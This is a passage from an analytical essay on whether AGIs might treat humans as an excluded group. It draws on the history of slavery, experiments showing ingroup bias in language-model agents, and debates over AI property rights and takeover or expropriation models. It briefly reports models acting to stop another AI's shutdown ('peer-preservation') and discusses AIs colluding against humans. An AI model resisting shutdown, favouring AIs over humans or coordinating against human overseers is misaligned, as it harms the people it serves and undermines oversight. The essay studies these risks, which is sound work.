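British emancipation does not fit directly either, because Parliament freed the slaves without giving them power over itself. It may fit indirectly, because if unrest in Britain helped to pass the Reform Act, it also helped to elect the Parliament that freed the slaves. Similarly, the February 1848 revolution in Paris brought in a government that gave all Frenchmen the vote and abolished colonial slavery. Slaves in Martinique revolted before the news arrived, and the governor freed them at once.

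### Threats and campaigns

Acemoglu and Robinson's account requires that the excluded can, at least occasionally, do enough damage to make sharing power the better choice for those who hold it. It also depends on their assumption that the vote is hard to take back, but black voters in the American South and at the Cape lost theirs after their protectors stopped defending them. France's new republic took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, two years after introducing it.

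In Kaufmann and Pape's account, the excluded need not threaten anyone, but some of the equals must care enough to accept a loss, have the political weight to make others go along, and be free to campaign. Britain's slave owners could never stop the petitions or ban the pamphlets, whereas American slaveholders kept antislavery literature out of the South. Even in the 1790s, when the British government was arresting radicals and banning meetings of more than fifty people, it left the religious organisations behind the abolition movement alone.

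## Whether agents with human-like social instincts favour their own kind

The British abolitionists campaigned for enslaved people who could do little to reward them, and many seem to have acted partly out of sympathy. Humans probably have some inborn capacity for sympathy, and one proposal for making AGI safe is to build the same capacity into it. But slaveholders and settlers had this capacity too, and many were no doubt kind to their families and neighbours. An AGI with human social instincts might likewise be kind to whoever it counted as its own, and that might mean other AGIs.

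### Byrnes's proposal

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has worked for several years on a proposal to give human-like social instincts to brain-like AGI, a hypothetical AGI that learns and forms its motives in ways modelled on the human brain. On his account, circuits deep in the brain send out a reward signal in response to things such as pain or eating when hungry, and the rest of the brain learns to want whatever tends to bring reward. Some of these circuits respond to other people. The programmers of a brain-like AGI would have to write its reward function, the code that produces this signal, so they could include a version of the social circuits.

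Byrnes uses the term "social-instinct AGI" for an AGI with human-like social instincts in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, which he revised in January 2026. Its designers would rely on those instincts rather than choose its exact goals, because the same instincts lead humans to behave altruistically some of the time. The alternative he discusses is a "controlled AGI", whose designers choose a particular goal and try to make the system pursue it.

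Two drives matter most. "Sympathy reward" makes people feel good when a friend or someone they admire is happy, and bad when that person suffers. "Approval reward" makes them feel good when such people think well of them, and over time it also makes them proud of things like being honest when nobody is watching. Byrnes wants both, because he thinks an AGI with sympathy reward alone might pursue human pleasure ruthlessly, for instance by strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. The pride and respect for norms that develop from approval reward would push it to let people live as they prefer. Humans also have reversed versions of these drives, which make them enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights, and he would leave those out.

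In a more recent essay, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he writes that he expects even his favourite version of this plan to fail, and prefers it only because the other plans look worse. He assumes that by default a brain-like AGI would be indifferent to human welfare. An AGI that cared about humans, but less than about its own kind, could still be much better than that.

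### How sympathy fails

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes lists five ways sympathy can fail to respond, with indifference to the suffering of slaves as an example. The simplest is not thinking about the sufferer. Most Britons who bought Caribbean sugar probably gave little thought to who had grown it until campaigners described the plantations. Someone may also look at a sufferer without seeing them as a person, or may see an enemy, whose suffering can feel good instead of bad. Sparta classed all its helots as enemies by declaring war on them every year. Sympathy is also weaker towards people who seem unimportant, and it doesn't respond to someone who seems to be doing well, which is how defenders of slavery often described slaves.

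People also have a motive to stop sympathising. Watching someone suffer is unpleasant, and they can end the feeling by looking away or deciding that the sufferer doesn't matter, usually with less effort than helping. Byrnes thinks people pay attention to suffering partly because they like to imagine others admiring their compassion. But where a person's equals disapproved of sympathy for the excluded, as in the slaveholding South, the wish for approval would have worked against it. A white man there who showed too much concern for slaves risked his neighbours' good opinion, and the minister Daniel Worth ended up in court.

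So leaving out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering would address only one of the five failures. The other four can happen without hatred. The Georgians who entered the land lotteries, for example, did not have to hate the Cherokees to take their farms.

### Which minds would trigger sympathy

Humans seem to be kinder to creatures that resemble them more closely. Most people care a great deal about other people, less about apes, even less about the animals they eat, and not at all about microbes. If the instinct is to be kind to whatever is like oneself, an AGI with the same instinct would favour other AGIs.

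Byrnes doubts that sympathy depends on likeness. He thinks the brainstem uses crude inborn detectors for faces, voices and ways of moving, and treats whatever triggers them as something like a person. Research on the face detector suggests it responds to little more than three dark blobs in an inverted triangle. Such crude detectors would explain why people feel for elephants, which are not much like humans but have appealing faces. If he is right, programmers could choose what triggers an AGI's sympathy. They could connect it to ordinary software that recognises human faces and speech, and the AGI would feel for humans however little it resembled them. Byrnes would tune its sympathy to people rather than animals, and expects that it would then treat animals well because most people want that.

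This works only if the programmers choose the triggers. They might instead let the drives emerge, for example by having many AGIs of similar power cooperate in a simulation and keeping the designs that did best. The drives would develop through interaction with other AGIs. Byrnes thinks nobody could predict whether such an AGI, on meeting humans, would treat them as part of its group, as outsiders, or as things to which its social instincts do not apply.

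The programmers also could not count on AGIs' sympathy for one another extending to humans. In Byrnes's account, a desire lasts only as long as it keeps predicting reward. Suppose an AGI got reward when other AGIs did well, and at first treated humans the same way because they also talk and make plans. It would get no reward when humans did well, so it would gradually learn the difference and stop caring about them. Human brains avoid this problem, he argues, because their reward circuits respond to learned resemblances. A person who shuts his eyes still fears the spider he saw a moment ago, although his inborn spider detector no longer has any visual input. An AGI's sympathy for humans would last only if its reward circuits responded to humans, either directly or through a resemblance that the circuits recognised.

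### Growing up among humans

AGIs that grew up among humans might see humans as their own kind. Farmers rely on something similar when they raise guard dogs among sheep so that the dogs will protect the flock. An AGI would also learn its language and much of its knowledge from people. If it trained in realistic simulations of human life, it would almost certainly notice that humans have minds, given how readily people see minds in animals and even in objects.

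People can recognise that others have minds and still refuse to accept them as equals. William Gooch wanted a law to humble free black Virginians because he knew they tended to think themselves as good as their neighbours. Many planters' children were cared for by enslaved nurses, and most of those who inherited slaves kept them.

Upbringing also depends on suitable instincts. Byrnes mentions people who raised wolves or chimpanzees kindly and got badly hurt. Jilk and colleagues, whose 2017 paper he discusses, therefore proposed building in the social drives first and then raising the AGI in a loving human family. Byrnes thinks this would probably work but might be too slow. Because computer chips are much faster than neurons, a brain-like AGI might run at a thousand times human speed and live through twenty years of experience in a week. Thousands of hours of conversation with a family would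 then take up most of the training time, and developers who skipped them would get ahead. He suggests that the AGI could learn mainly by watching videos of people. Unlike parents, its programmers might also be able to choose whom it admired.

The difference in speed would also matter after training. At a thousand times human speed, waiting ten seconds for a person to answer would feel like waiting nearly three hours, so an AGI would probably talk and work mostly with other AGIs. Byrnes expects brain-like AGIs to keep learning throughout their lives, and he compares them to children who move to a distant city and find that different habits suit them better. He thinks their early years would still have some influence. People from different cultures keep different ideas of a good life, and an AGI might be able to fix its early desires permanently by editing its own code. If it did not, its years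 among humans might matter less as it spent more time among AGIs.

Competition could have a similar effect. In a world with many AGIs, Byrnes expects competitive pressure to replace generous ones with selfish ones. An AGI that spent time and money on humans out of sympathy would be at a disadvantage to one that didn't, at least where nobody rewarded the sympathy.

### Good behaviour without the risk of exposure

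People often behave well partly because they might be caught misbehaving. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines a debate about this between an optimist and a pessimist. The pessimist thinks the drive for approval produces cooperation only among people of comparable power, who can catch and shame one another. On this view, a far more capable AGI could deceive humans with no realistic chance of exposure, so nothing would restrain it.

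Byrnes's optimist answers that approval also produces pride, which doesn't depend on an audience. Byrnes, for example, worries about being caught in a lie even by someone who wouldn't much mind, but he is hardly bothered by annoying people with an opinion he is confident is right. So he seems to care more about being honest than about avoiding disapproval. The pessimist objects that people with unchecked power tend to behave badly. The optimist replies that Lee Kuan Yew, who governed Singapore for some thirty years, stayed fairly humble. Byrnes concludes that some good motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in a particular kind of setup.

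Lee is one example, and he had less power over Singaporeans than masters had over slaves or helots. The masters' record supports the pessimist, because their pride in honourable conduct often did not extend to the people they owned. Byrnes mostly considers a single dominant AGI. A society of AGIs might make the problem worse because, if pride needs occasional reminders, its members could provide them by catching and shaming one another for cheating AGIs, but perhaps not for mistreating humans.

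### Human favouritism in experiments

The historical cases involved land, labour and fear, so they cannot show how much favouritism people would display without those motives. Psychologists have tried to find out with minimal-group experiments, which sort people into meaningless groups and measure whether they favour their own.

Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, published the best-known experiments on favouritism between arbitrary groups in 1970. In the first, 64 schoolboys aged 14 and 15 guessed the number of dots on a screen. The experimenters told each boy privately whether he was an overestimator or an underestimator, but had assigned these groups at random. Each boy then divided small sums of money between two others, never himself, knowing only their code numbers and groups. When one recipient came from each group, most boys gave more to the member of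 their own. In a second experiment, 48 boys believed they were grouped by whether they preferred the paintings of Klee or Kandinsky. Many of them accepted less money for their own group if this put it further ahead of the other.

The boys had only the group labels to go on, so they may have guessed that the experimenters expected them to use the labels. They may also have assumed that the other boys in their group would favour them in return.

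A 2006 experiment by Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr, run with two indigenous groups in Papua New Guinea, bears more directly on the hope that AGIs would police one another. One player received ten kina, the local currency, and could share it with a second player who had nothing. A third player watched and could pay to punish a selfish division. Each kina spent this way took three from the first player. The researchers varied which players came from the same group. Observers punished much more when the second player belonged to their own group, whichever group the first player came from. First players also shared less when the observer was from their own group, because they expected leniency.

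Observers with human-like instincts would therefore enforce norms unevenly. They might punish an AGI that stole from another AGI and do much less about one that stole from a human, even if they all sincerely disapproved of theft.

Favouritism in experiments is usually modest. Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu combined more than 200 comparisons in a 2014 meta-analysis and found that people cooperated more with members of their own group by 0.32 standard deviations. At that size, someone playing with a member of their own group will be more cooperative than someone playing with an outsider about 59 times in 100. The effect was 0.42 in games where players' results depended on each other's choices, and only 0.19 where one player simply decided how much to give away. It was also stronger when both sides knew each other's group. So a good part of the favouritism seems to come from expecting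 cooperation in return. People in these experiments discriminated mainly by helping insiders rather than by trying to harm outsiders.

On this evidence, a mere label probably cannot explain why Athenians kept slaves. People who profited from slavery and conquest had much stronger reasons to exclude others than the boys in Tajfel's experiments did. But if expecting something in return strengthens favouritism, AGIs that depended on one another and not on humans would have a further reason to favour their own kind.

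### Agents dividing points

Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so researchers cannot run such experiments on one, but they can run them on language-model agents, which are AI systems that use a large language model to decide and act. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, copied Tajfel's method with 64 agents in two groups. An agent divided points between two others by choosing one of thirteen columns in a table. Each step towards one end of the table gave more to one recipient and less to the other. There were three kinds of table. When an agent favoured its own group, the other group lost half as many points as the agent's group gained, the same number, or twice as many, depending on the table.

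When both recipients came from the same group, the agents tended to choose near the middle. When one came from each group, their choices shifted towards their own group, and the difference was statistically significant with all three tables. When the researchers then told the agents that the other group consisted entirely of humans, their choices went back to the middle and no longer differed reliably from those they made when both recipients came from the same group.

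Wang and colleagues explain this by saying that the agents learned to favour their own side from human writing, but also learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which overrides the habit when they know they are dealing with a human. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test where either tendency came from. Many psychology textbooks describe Tajfel's experiments, so a model may also recognise the set-up and reproduce the well-known result. The agents were dividing other people's points, so treating humans fairly required no sacrifice from them.

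According to the paper, the bias can persist when an agent is unsure whether the other party is human. If the finding holds up, this is a weakness, because an agent that deals with people through text often has no good way to check. Uncertainty about status protected slaves in the streets of Athens, but here it seems to have worked against humans, because the agents gave them the benefit of the norm only when confident that they were human. A developer could try to reverse this by making agents treat an unknown party as human.

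### Agents following a wrong majority

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave twelve open-weight language models questions from nine sets of tasks, including science questions and logic puzzles. The models also saw the answers of seven other participants, who all gave the same wrong answer. The researchers counted how often a model switched from the answer it gave on its own to the majority's, first without labels on the participants and then with them. Without labels, the models switched 13.3 per cent of the time.

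| Groups | Wrong majority from the model's own group (%) | Wrong majority from the other group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| AI and human | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| Own model family and GPT models | 16.4 | 6.9 |

The models believed a wrong majority more often when it consisted of AIs. There was no clear evidence that they gave human majorities less weight, since the small drop from 13.3 to 11.8 per cent could easily be chance. They gave less weight to the GPT models, and least to the other colour group, although its label was meaningless.

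One possible reason is that developers train models to defer to people, which could cancel the usual distrust of outsiders. Another is that the models already assumed unlabelled participants were human, so adding the label "human" would change little. Soffer and colleagues raise both possibilities but cannot tell them apart. Either way, the models followed wrong AIs 5.6 percentage points more often than wrong humans. A model might have a sensible reason for this, since AIs may well do better than most people on such questions, but that would not explain why the models trusted their own colour group.

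In experiments on people, one dissenter who gives the right answer usually makes it much easier to resist a wrong majority. But when the wrong majority came from the model's own group and the lone correct answer came from the other group, the models' conformity rose to 21.4 per cent, averaged over the three kinds of group. Hearing the correct answer from an outsider seems to have made the models more likely to side with the wrong majority. The effect was weakest when the outsider was human.

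Most of these effects disappeared when the researchers asked the models to reason step by step before answering. Conformity to an unlabelled majority fell to 6.7 per cent, and the group labels made no reliable difference on average, though a small effect remained for the colour groups. The most capable AI systems now usually reason before they answer, so the figures in the table probably overstate the problem for them on questions like these. Group labels also affected the models less than they affected people. In a 1990 experiment by the psychologist Dominic Abrams and colleagues, on which Soffer and colleagues based theirs, people followed an obviously wrong majority 32 per cent of the time without group labels, 58 per cent when it came from their own group, and 8 per cent when it came from another.

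Conformity measures trust in someone's answers, so it is only an indirect sign of concern for their welfare. An agent could rely on other AIs for facts and still protect humans, but people who have stopped listening to a group may also miss its complaints. Soffer and colleagues mention the agents in the Hugging Face breach, who called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective" and pressed one another to follow the group's norms. This suggests that agents can form a group identity without a researcher assigning one, but it doesn't show how they regarded humans.

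### Preferring machine-written text

An AI may favour other AIs without knowing it. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI AI Bias*, had language models choose between two advertisements for the same product, one written by a person and one by a model. They used 109 products. A second experiment used 100 scientific papers, each with one abstract written by a person and one by a model. Nobody told the models who wrote each text.

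Most models preferred the machine-written version, especially when GPT-4 had written it. GPT-4 chose its own advertisement almost nine times in ten and its own abstract 77 per cent of the time. Models also tended to pick whichever text came first, so the researchers showed each pair in both orders. That tendency probably still hid some of the preference, because a model that often picks the first text will split its choices more evenly between the human and machine versions.

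The models may have preferred the machine's version because it was better written. To check, the researchers asked research assistants to choose without knowing who wrote each version. The assistants preferred GPT-4's abstracts 60 per cent of the time, so quality could explain a good part of the models' preference for them. But they chose GPT-4's advertisements only 28 per cent of the time, so quality, at least as people judge it, cannot explain why GPT-4 chose them so often. Laurito and colleagues call their human sample small and preliminary, and the models they tested are now old.

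Even the advertisement result may not show loyalty to other AIs, since a model could just find text like its own more convincing. But if AI agents did most of the buying, sellers who could not afford a model to write their advertisements would lose business whether or not the agents regarded humans as outsiders.

In 2026, researchers reported that some advanced models in their tests acted to stop people from shutting down another AI system, though nobody had asked them to protect it. The researchers called this "peer-preservation". Critics replied that the tests used contrived scenarios that strongly encouraged this behaviour, so the models may have been acting out a familiar story rather than showing loyalty to other AIs.

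### From language models to brain-like AGI

A language model first learns to predict human writing, and its developers then train it further to be helpful. Nothing in this process resembles Byrnes's circuits. A model that favours its own colour group is probably reproducing a pattern in what people write, and its experience of other agents has given it no reward for caring about them. These experiments are therefore very weak evidence about whether an AGI with built-in sympathy would feel more for AGIs than for humans. That would depend on what its programmers connected the sympathy to and on how the AGI learned afterwards.

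The tests are more informative about what an AGI could learn from people. Agents can learn to favour their own side without anyone intending to teach them, and one sentence in a prompt is enough to bring this out. A brain-like AGI would probably learn from the same books and videos. If Byrnes is right that people adopt the values of those they admire, an AGI might learn to treat insiders and outsiders differently from the people its programmers chose as its models, and it might then treat humans as outsiders.

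More encouragingly, the models in both studies treated humans differently from other outsiders. They gave humans a fair share of the points and did not discount their answers, though they did not count them as members of the group. If training can give humans a protected place, perhaps they need not persuade AGIs that they are the same kind of being. But in these studies no agent had to give up anything it wanted in order to treat humans fairly, and the humans had nothing worth taking. A protected place can survive without protecting much, as the Māori seats in New Zealand's parliament show.

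The protection would also have to last as the world changed. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes a dilemma. If programmers keep correcting an AGI's reactions with new examples of what is good or bad, new technology will eventually produce cases where the examples no longer reflect what the programmers meant. If they stop, the AGI's understanding of the world will keep changing until the old examples mean something different to it. Sympathy that responds to human faces and voices would run into this problem quickly, because an AGI can have a human face and voice too. The detectors that programmers installed to make an AGI feel for people might then also make it feel for other AGIs.

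## Whether AGIs that keep property rights among themselves would keep them for humans

An AGI that felt no sympathy for humans might still leave their property alone out of self-interest. People rarely rob strangers they dislike, partly because they want the law to protect their own property. Several writers hope AGIs would reason the same way.

### The Alaska argument

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights* (last edited in January 2026), asks why the other American states don't take Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property. They could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but more because total expropriation would damage trust in property everywhere.

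He argues that AIs that owned property would be in the same position. If a group of them robbed the humans, each would have to wonder whether it was next. Even an AI that nobody robbed would find less to buy, because others would stop working and investing. His example is Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned the peasants' crops. The economy collapsed, and Lenin restored some private property within a few years.

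The argument holds even if AIs don't like humans, fear them or need their work. If humans lived entirely off investments, taking those investments would still weaken the property rights that also protected the AIs. But the AIs must own something, or they would have nothing to lose. Assadi thinks having something to lose could restrain even a paperclip maximiser, the stock AI safety example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips. It could work, invest and buy paperclips, and might expect to get more of them that way than by a risky revolt.

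He adds that letting AIs own property would give companies a reason to solve alignment, the problem of giving AIs the goals their makers intend. An AI that kept its own wages would repay its training costs only if it wanted to, so companies would have to train AIs that wanted to.

Assadi admits that all this depends on AIs having no better rule to switch to. He considers three alternatives: property rights only for a single superintelligent AI, only for beings with superhuman coordination skills, or only for AIs. The first would require one AI to become far more capable than all others. He gives the most likely route to this, an explosive feedback loop in which AIs improve their own software, a 5 to 10 per cent chance, though he says the data are noisy. Property rights only for AIs would be the Herrenvolk arrangement, with humans as the excluded group.

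### Hanson's preference for law

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made an earlier case in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Most of his students wanted future robots to be weak and stay lower in status than humans, while many AI researchers he met wanted capable robots but thought it vital that they have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were worrying about the wrong thing. Someone choosing a foreign country to retire in would care more about whether the inhabitants respected a foreigner's savings than about their answers to surveys on values. He argued that people will be like those retirees when robots are much more capable than they are, and could live well if the robots keep the peace with humans under the law robots use among themselves.

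Commenters objected that robots might exterminate humans. Hanson replied the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, quoting his 1994 essay on uploads (computer copies of particular human brains). He wrote that short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but blond people might then be killed next week. A group that lives among the others would also hear of a plan to kill it early, and could retaliate or suggest a different victim. He saw no more reason for well-integrated robots to exterminate humans than for people today to exterminate the retired. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* he added that trade, contracts and treaties already keep the peace between people who look, talk and act differently.

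Retirees are a poor comparison for humans among AGIs. Nearly every worker expects to retire, so a worker who voted to seize pensions would be voting to lose his own, whereas no AI expects to become human. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that compassion may also protect the old. It suggests looking instead at how people treat those whom most of them wouldn't mind robbing, such as hated minorities, and guesses that law still protects such people somewhat.

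The same post explains how a clear line between humans and AIs would make it easier to rob humans. Normally a conspirator risks punishment because he cannot be sure that others will join him. If society is cleanly divided, everyone on the stronger side can guess that the rest will join, and nobody needs to organise in secret. A clean division also makes robbing the weaker side look like a special case that won't happen again. The post therefore recommends many kinds of robots and mixtures of human and machine, all under one set of laws, so that no obvious line exists.

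### Hens, mice and mutual inspection

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reply to arguments like these in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that many comparable AIs will exist, since one may dominate the others or several may merge. Even if there are many, they argue, the AIs could honour one another's property rights and violate those of humans without contradiction. They compare this to a person who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen and doesn't conclude that the farmer is a thief. They think all the AIs would much prefer this arrangement to pretending that slow, stupid primates own most of the Earth.

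They also expect AIs to have ways of trusting one another that humans lack. Two AIs might inspect each other's minds or redesign themselves to be easier to check. They could also jointly build a third AI to represent them both. Humans could not take part because they could not tell a fair design from a fraudulent one. This bears on Assadi's argument, since an AI that could verify its partners' intentions would have less reason to fear being expropriated next.

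Assadi doubts that the checks would work so well, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and a party could hide a back door in a jointly built AI. This is a good objection to the claim that AIs would coordinate perfectly, but the checks need only make an AI's fear of being the next victim small compared with its share of the spoils. An abstract for a lecture at the University of Oxford, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), suggests a further worry. Rules help people partly because people forget things, show favouritism and struggle to coordinate, so agents without these weaknesses have less reason to value the rule of law.

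Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. The options for each decision are laid out on a board, and the humans are supposed to obey whichever one the mice run across. Few people would expect the mice to stay in charge, though nobody could predict when the humans would revolt.

Assadi answers that humans, unlike mice, can negotiate. A man who sells ice cream on a beach is far less sophisticated than Amazon, yet Amazon does not take his cart. But a government stronger than Amazon protects the man, and Amazon didn't write the laws against theft. In a society of AIs, the strongest AIs might write and enforce the laws themselves.

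### Hume's weaker creatures

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume argued that the rules of justice, including property, exist because they are useful to people who need one another and can hurt one another. He then imagined a rational species living among humans but too weak in body and mind ever to resist them. He thought humans would owe these creatures gentle treatment but not justice, and that "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". This is close to what the Athenian envoys told the Melians, except that Hume added a duty to be gentle.

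Hume thought that people stood in this relation to animals. He also thought that Europeans had been tempted to imagine they stood in it to the Indians, and so had abandoned justice and even humanity towards them. He added that men, if united, were strong enough to keep women in slavery, but that women could usually break up the men's alliance. So a weak group may gain rights by dividing the strong.

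The philosopher Brian Barry objected in 1978 that people don't normally think justice stops applying when power is very unequal, and that they think it matters especially then. Someone who robs a helpless person wrongs him at least as much as someone who robs an equal. This seems right as ethics, but it would protect humans from AGIs only if the AGIs cared about justice. Hume gives a plausible account of what parties do when their only reason to respect property is its usefulness to themselves.

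### A model of deterrence

The fear of being next can be put into a small model. Suppose that an AI owns *w* and would get *s* as its share of what the AIs took from humans. Let *p* be the chance that, once such seizures have begun, other AIs will later take everything it has. If its property is otherwise safe, and fighting costs nothing, the AI does better by refusing to join when

p(w + s) > s

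In Assadi's example, $1 trillion shared among some 340 million Americans is about $3,000 each. Someone with $200,000 should oppose the seizure if it raises their chance of losing everything by more than about 1.5 percentage points. That is a low threshold, and with forty-nine other state borders, they would have good reason to worry.

Suppose that 100 equally strong AIs own 10 units each and humans own 200 units between them. If the AIs rob the humans and split the proceeds equally, each AI gains 2 units and then has 12 to lose, so it should refuse if its chance of being a later victim is above one in six. But if there is a sharp line between humans and AIs, robbing the humans is little evidence about which AI would be robbed next, or whether any would be. If the chance is one in a hundred, the expected loss is 0.12 units and the gain is 2, so every AI should join.

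The result depends heavily on who owns what. If each AI owned 100 units instead of 10, a chance of about 2 per cent of being robbed later would be enough to deter it from joining in the seizure of human property, which supports Assadi's proposal to let AIs get rich. If humans owned 9,000 units and the AIs 10 each, each AI's share of the seized property would be 90 units, and it should join unless the chance of being robbed later was at least 90 per cent. Human property is therefore least safe when humans own nearly everything, as they would when AIs first gained property rights.

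Suppose instead that the AIs differ in strength, with 25 in each of four tiers, and that weaker AIs are more likely to be robbed later. Each AI still owns 10 and would gain 2.

| Tier | Strength of each AI | Chance of being a later victim | Expected loss | Net gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 4 | 60% | 7.2 | −5.2 |
| Second | 5 | 40% | 4.8 | −2.8 |
| Third | 6 | 25% | 3.0 | −1.0 |
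| Strongest | 7 | 5% | 0.6 | +1.4 |

Only the strongest tier gains. The other three tiers hold more than two-thirds of the AIs' total strength, and they have reason to defend the humans even if they don't care about them.

The stronger AIs can overcome this by sharing what they take among fewer AIs. If only the top two tiers took part, each member would get 4, still more than the third tier's expected loss, which would rise to 3.5. The two tiers together have about 59 per cent of the strength, so the weaker tiers could stop them only if the humans added strength equal to nearly a fifth of the AIs' combined total. The humans might also pay the third tier to stay out, but the strongest tier could raise its offer, and outbidding it could cost the humans more than a third of what they own.

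All the chances in the table depend on the assumption that seizing property from humans would lead to seizures from AIs. If the AIs could credibly agree to stop after seizing humans' property, the weaker tiers would have little to fear and would join the seizure too.

### The model and the historical record

The Cherokee land lotteries fit the model's case of a sharp line between in-group and out-group. The prizes were large, and white Georgians had almost no reason to fear that the state would take their own farms next.

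The prediction about weaker insiders has a more mixed record. Some did join the excluded. According to Xenophon, Cinadon, who was not one of the Spartan Equals, planned a revolt around 399 BC with helots, freed helots and others whom the Equals ruled, but the ephors arrested him first. Poor whites also joined the excluded in Bacon's Rebellion and in the Populist campaigns of the 1890s. After the rebellion, Virginia's rulers gave poor whites privileges, which resembles the strong tiers' best strategy of raising the weaker insiders' share and lowering their fear of being excluded next.

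But the poor whites in Alabama who voted for the constitution that disfranchised many of them did the opposite of what the model predicts. Northern opposition to the gag rule fits the model better, because slaveholders had by then threatened northerners' own right to petition. AIs might be better than the Alabama voters at judging when they are in danger themselves.

Two cases from southern Africa support Assadi's view better. After Zimbabwe's government began seizing white-owned farms in 2000, banks could no longer rely on farmland as security for loans, and the economy shrank by well over a third in eight years, though reckless money printing and other policies also did damage. In South Africa, whites lost political power in 1994 but still own most of the private farmland, partly because the new leaders feared scaring off investors. Unlike the mice in the imaginary city, this minority has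 kept its property for three decades under a government it doesn't control, and it has also kept skills and capital that the country needs.

White farmers in Zimbabwe held title deeds that banks and courts recognised, whereas Georgia's law never treated the Cherokees as full owners. This suggests that humans would be safer if AIs joined the existing property system than if they started their own. But German Jews were also full citizens with recognised titles. The Nazi government pushed them out of business from 1933 and forced them to sell in 1938, yet the economy kept growing and other Germans bought their firms cheaply. Assadi himself cites Martin Niemöller, the Lutheran pastor who first supported Hitler and turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry. Niemöller famously regretted not speaking out earlier, when the victims belonged to other groups.

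Assadi thinks Andrew Jackson's removal of the Cherokees was probably a mistake even in selfish terms, because it gave other tribes less reason to trust American offers and so made later wars costlier. That may be true for the country, but the lottery winners did not bear most of the cost. He points out that some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule until 1948, though the British needed local allies. The clearest case he knows of rational total expropriation is Tasmania, where the colonists found no authorities to negotiate with. He concludes that humans would be in most danger if they suddenly met a separate and very powerful society of AIs, and in least danger if many kinds of AIs gradually joined mixed organisations.

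### Contracts as a reason for peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), published in the Virginia Law Review, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue for AI rights on different grounds. They assume that AGIs will have goals that conflict with human goals, and power roughly comparable to that of humans. Under present law an AI is its owner's property. A company has reason to switch off or retrain an AI that does not do quite what it wants, and the AI has reason to prevent this. Salib and Goldstein count anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals as an attack, and they give each side these payoffs, with the AIs' first:

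| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore humans** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. Attacking is better either way, and the same is true for humans, so both attack and each get 1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if neither had attacked.

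Threatening AIs with punishment would not help, since they already expect humans to shut them down. A right not to be deleted might help, if humans could still make the AIs work for them. Salib and Goldstein suppose that such a right would give obedient but exploited AIs a payoff of 1,500 and leave humans 3,500. The AIs would then obey, because they would get only 1,000 by fighting. But no such right would work if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience attractive, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring the AIs. The AIs would also doubt the promise, because every concession to them would leave humans worse off.

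Contracts leave both sides better off. No court could enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, since a successful breach would leave nobody to sue. Courts could enforce small bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a vaccine. To make these bargains worth having, AIs would also need to own property and to sue people who harmed them. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each round of trade gives each side 3. After 1,667 rounds this comes to more than 5,000, and the payoffs become:

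| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs trade** | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

If both sides expect trade to continue, neither gains by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and write that including it would generally just require more rounds. That holds only if the discounting is slight. If each round is worth a fraction δ of the one before, the total from trade can never exceed 3/(1 − δ), so trade beats a 5,000 prize only if δ is above 0.9994. A risk that trade will end has the same effect. If that risk is one in a thousand each round, the total is worth about 3,000 and attacking is better from the start. Salib and Goldstein stress that the numbers are only illustrative, but in any version the expected length of the relationship matters a great deal.

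Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking. If one side thinks the other is equally likely to attack or trade, attacking gives it 3,000 on average and trading gives it half the value of trade. It should then trade only if trade is worth more than 6,000, which takes more than 2,000 rounds. Salib and Goldstein think law can help here, because granting AIs rights would show them that humans meant to trade.

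They cite evidence that trade is associated with peace, including less religious conflict in Indian towns with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims. But the parties in such cases could usually hurt each other. The model depends on humans having something to sell, and because it treats the AIs as one player, it cannot include an AI's fear of being robbed by other AIs, which is central to Assadi's argument.

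### Whether human work would keep its value

Salib and Goldstein concede that if humans had nothing to offer, the AIs' best strategy would again be to seize human resources. But they think comparative advantage could keep human work valuable even after AIs become better at every task. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, giving up $500 in earnings. An accountant would take an hour but charge only $300, so the lawyer hires the accountant.

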